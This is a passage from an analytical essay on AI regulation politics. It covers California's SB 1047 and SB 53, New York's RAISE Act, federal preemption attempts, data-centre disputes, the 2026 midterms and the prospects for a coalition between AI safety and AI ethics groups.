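The bill's three sponsors supported it for different reasons. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED that people did not have to find extinction plausible to support it, because AI could also help hackers bring down infrastructure. In a California Senate press release, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power, objected to Big Tech's "unchecked power". The third sponsor was the youth-led campaign Encode Justice. The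 consumer group Consumer Watchdog also supported the bill, because legislators had failed to regulate social media in time.

Industry associations opposed the bill. OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate AI instead, and eight members of Congress urged a veto, Fortune (2024) reported. In August Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred, according to THE Journal (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, without considering whether people used them for high-risk decisions. Ethics researchers had made much the same criticism of compute thresholds, but here it helped defeat a bill without producing rules on use.

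### A broader alliance for SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and protect some whistleblowers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators weakened the bill further before passing it. They removed independent audits, took contractors out of the whistleblower rules and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

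The committee's two analyses list the organisations that had registered a position on each bill.

| Organisation | Main concern | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | AI safety and young people | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Economic Security California Action | Economic power | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Catastrophic risk | Sponsor | Not listed |
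| Redwood Research | Catastrophic risk | Support | Support |
| Future of Life Institute | Catastrophic risk | Not listed | Support |
| SEIU California | Workers | Support | Support |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Workers | Not listed | Support |
| Oakland Privacy | Surveillance | Support if amended | Support |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Digital rights | Support if amended | Not listed |
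| American Civil Liberties Union | Civil rights | Not listed | Not listed |
| AI Now Institute | Corporate power | Not listed | Not listed |

By 2025, unions, privacy campaigners and children's groups had joined the safety organisations, but some of the best-known rights organisations were not on the list. Their absence is weak evidence that they disagreed, because groups with few staff choose which bills to follow. The June 2024 list also omits later supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, whose executive director defended SB 1047 in Semafor.

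Unions gained less from the 2025 session than safety groups did. They sponsored SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss workers, but Newsom vetoed it two weeks after signing SB 53. SB 53 did give unions three of the 14 seats on a body that will plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Three more seats go to ethicists, consumer advocates and similar representatives. But the body can't start work until the state funds it.

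SB 53 also bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Many California legislators later resisted similar federal limits on state law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests found an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

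The American Innovators Network, an industry group, signed lobbying contracts worth over $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements against this and other New York bills. One contract included "grassroots mobilization", so the governor could mistake a company-funded campaign for spontaneous public concern. The AI Alliance (2025) opposed the bill on behalf of open-source developers. Labour groups and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton supported it.

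More than 150 parents, some of them bereaved, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill unchanged, in a letter organised by The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether. They expected young people to be the first victims of unsafe systems. Their support helped the campaign, but the bill dealt with mass-casualty disasters, so a company could comply fully and still sell a chatbot that harmed individual children.

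Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to align it with California's law, which does not ban releasing dangerous models. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. Hochul had objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies, welcomed the alignment.

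### How preemption works

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can expressly forbid states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find that a federal law implicitly preempts a state law, for example because nobody could comply with both.

Congress can make a federal rule a ceiling or a floor. Suppose the rule required companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. If it were a ceiling, no state could require a report within 24 hours. If it were a floor, a state could require the faster report but could not give companies a week.

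| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in a federal budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order creating a task force to sue states and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws | No court ruling by late November 2026 |
| March 2026 | A White House framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not enacted |
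| June 2026 | The draft Great American AI Act, with three years' preemption of laws on AI development | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal law implicitly preempts conflicting state AI laws | Still only a proposal in late November |
| November 2026 | A plan to rewrite the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill, so that federal rules would be a floor | Awaiting the new Congress |

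The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a rights group, fought each federal attempt to override state AI laws from December 2025 onwards. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC says the same of the Federal Trade Commission. These are good arguments against an executive order or an agency's statement, but they don't apply to Congress, which clearly can preempt state law.

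States may weaken their AI laws before any court rules on them. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 the state replaced the act with a law that mainly requires notice. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

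### Who would trade state law for a federal one

Opposition to the 2025 ban was broad, partly because the ban offered states nothing in return. Safety groups, unions, rights groups and state attorneys general all campaigned against it, and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, attacked it as a gift to Silicon Valley. Its defeat did not show what the same groups would do if Congress offered a serious safety law in exchange for preemption.

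The Great American AI Act came closer to such an offer. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed federal duties on large frontier developers, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general could have helped enforce the duties. In return, states would have lost their laws specifically regulating how companies develop models, including the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

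Two safety groups rejected the draft's terms. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected more conditionally, saying a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Unions and consumer advocates also opposed the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

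Others are more open to a federal replacement. Anthropic supported SB 53 but wrote that Congress would ideally regulate frontier safety. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author in the State Assembly, also thinks a federal law would be best, but preferred having a state law while no federal one existed.

Groups concerned mainly with catastrophe could benefit if Congress replaced the three states' similar disclosure laws with a federal law requiring independent audits. A report published in California does not make a dangerous model safer for people in Ohio. The federal law would cover the whole country and be stronger than any of the state laws.

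Rights, privacy and labour groups depend on a much larger body of state law. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute, but Illinois has since 2008 let people sue over the misuse of their fingerprints and face scans. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. Illinois also prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. If Congress overrode laws like these in exchange for requiring audits of catastrophic risk, the people they protect would lose enforceable rights and get almost no protection from the harms they already face.

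The FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan, would avoid much of this loss. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their general laws and their rules for organisations that use AI. If the invented welfare office were in an American state, that state could still require it to check for wrongful refusals. A rule making the system's supplier publish tests for discrimination would be more open to challenge, because a court might treat it as risk transparency. If the office had adapted a model itself, its lawyers might argue that it was a developer.

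Trahan's plan to make the bill a minimum standard would let more protective state laws stand, but someone would have to judge which laws qualified. For example, a state might require a report within 24 hours but only after a death, while the federal rule allowed 72 hours and covered near misses, and neither would be clearly more protective. Congress could avoid this problem by letting companies comply with both laws.

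### Two appeals to government

In July 2025, as the White House prepared to publish its AI Action Plan, more than 90 organisations signed a rival People's AI Action Plan. The signatories included the AI Now Institute and labour, consumer and environmental justice groups. They objected to technology and oil lobbyists writing the rules, and asked the government to put public well-being, shared prosperity and a sustainable future first. The document is closer to a statement of principles than a programme, because it describes no assembly, vote or veto through which the public could decide.

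A year later, in late July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter about the speed of AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports 1,224 signatures, and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories warned that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They wanted governments to be able to slow development if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

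An early count of the letter's signatures found 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind, together about 4 per cent of the three companies' combined staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter. These employees know the technology better than almost anyone, but most still work for companies whose products they might have to restrain.

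The letter mentions "society at large" but gives the public no role. Jason Wolfe, a signatory at OpenAI, argued in a personal statement that democratic processes should determine the pace of progress and that the public needs much more information first. Wolfe asked for greater transparency about training and the models that companies use internally.

The two appeals are compatible in principle, since a government could build the means to slow AI development and also protect workers. But they conflict over who should design those means. OpenAI said it hoped to join other laboratories in contributing to work led by the US government, whereas the signatories of the People's AI Action Plan had organised specifically against companies' influence on AI policy.

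### Local votes on data centres

Residents have often had more direct power over data centres than over AI models. To build a data centre, a company needs land, electricity and usually planning permission, which local officials can refuse. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for Project Blue, a large data centre, after residents objected to its use of water and power.

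The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a design that used less water. Residents had improved the design and protected the city's water supply, but they had not stopped the data centre. If one town refuses a project, the developer may move it to another that needs the tax revenue more. The refusal also does not limit what a company may train there.

State officials can influence more projects at once. In November 2025, voters in Georgia, where data centres had driven up demand for power, replaced two Republican members of the commission that regulates electricity prices. The winning Democrats had campaigned mainly on household bills.

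Some politicians have linked these local disputes to wider fears about AI. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, citing jobs and democratic control as well as energy. A moratorium would probably slow frontier development, which many safety advocates want, but it would also restrict computing for hospitals and ordinary businesses. Not all advocates of slower development want to be associated with opponents of data centres. Mowshowitz complains that opponents equated the employees' letter with joining the "anti-datacenter crowd".

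### The 2026 midterms

Technology investors entered the midterm elections with far more money than safety groups. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with over $100 million. It chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first named target and spent millions against him, according to The Tech Oversight Project. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

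The advertisements were often about issues other than AI. Leading the Future's network attacked Bores over the immigration work of Palantir, a software company that had once employed him, even though a Palantir co-founder was among the fund's donors. A candidate who loses after such a campaign did not necessarily lose because voters disliked AI regulation. Heavy spending may still frighten other legislators into avoiding AI regulation.

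Rights groups are in a weaker position in this contest. US tax law bars charities from supporting or opposing candidates, so many rights groups cannot counter a political fund with election spending of their own, although unions and separate campaign organisations can. Safety groups had a frontier company as a major donor, which helped them compete but tied part of the campaign for regulation to a company that regulation would affect.

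Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. These subjects are closer to the ethics community's concerns than to the risk of extinction. Transformer found in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favouring safety had done well. But it judged that AI had not seemed to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures, which makes it hard to claim a mandate for any particular AI law.

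Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Ethics researchers have long worried that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI already harms. Britain offers a test of this worry, because public alarm about catastrophe rose sharply after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harms such as damage to mental health.

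Neither concern led to a general AI bill that autumn. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres and its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, called this an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed work in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban, and the law does little about models trained abroad.

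Narayan's reasons for not legislating did not involve favouring one kind of harm over the other. Parliament examined both kinds that year, through the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry into discrimination and surveillance and the Commons business committee's report on frontier safety. It had loosened the rules on fully automated decisions in June 2025, well before Coxon's resignation. The frontier safety campaign did not win its own law either, which suggests that attention to catastrophe was not the main obstacle to protecting claimants.

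Crowding out is easier to see inside a single agency. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on serious security risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the new remit explicitly excluded bias. An institute with a fixed staff must choose what to test, so work on one danger can displace work on another even when the public cares about both.

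The best evidence about public opinion comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed randomly chosen participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants were generally more concerned about the immediate harms.

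Random assignment makes this strong evidence against a simple trade-off in people's minds, at least shortly after reading. The experiments did not measure how legislators divide their time or donors divide their money. A foundation that gives $1 million to study loss of control cannot give the same $1 million to a disability charity, even if its staff worry about both.

### A coalition against concentrated power

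If public concern about one danger does not reduce concern about the other, a joint campaign could draw on both. In *The Age of AI Anxiety*, Tran (2025) argues for an "unlikely coalition" between safety advocates and people who are sceptical of catastrophe, reasoning that the power of a few companies harms both groups. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing and own shares in AI developers. Outsiders can do little to stop a company with that much power from taking risks with other people's lives or ignoring complaints about discrimination.

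Tran cites as a precedent a 1940s meatpacking union in which Black and white workers, whom employers had played off against each other, won higher wages together. The comparison fits the defeat of the 2025 ban on state laws well, because the ban would have hurt every group in the coalition. It fits less well when legislators can offer each group a separate deal. Higher wages benefited both groups of workers, but a federal safety law with broad preemption could satisfy one part of an AI coalition at the other's expense.

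Some ethics researchers reject the alliance on principle. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) argue that the movements behind much AI safety work and the race to build superhuman AI both have intellectual roots in eugenics. On this view, safety advocates who want to build such systems carefully are still helping to build them. Other critics think warnings of extinction advertise how powerful AI products are, or distrust groups funded by people invested in AI companies.

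These objections apply much more strongly to campaigns funded by a frontier company than to campaigns to stop superintelligence altogether. Groups can also cooperate without sharing a philosophy. Oakland Privacy and the Future of Life Institute both supported SB 53 without having to agree on the probability of extinction. A rights group could protect itself by making its support conditional on a clause preserving state civil-rights, privacy and labour law, and by withdrawing if its allies traded the clause away.

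Opposing concentrated power also means different things in practice. Tran wants regulators to separate chip makers from cloud companies, and cloud companies from model developers. If that helped more companies compete at the frontier, the coordinated slowdown that many safety advocates want could be harder to achieve. Competition law can also obstruct a slowdown, because rivals that agree to delay products may be acting as a cartel. Geoff Penington of OpenAI acknowledged this obstacle when he signed the employees' letter. Congress could permit agreements on safety under public supervision while still forbidding deals on prices or wages. Unions and consumer groups would have good reason to ask to be among the supervisors, since the companies would otherwise negotiate in private with the officials meant to restrain them.
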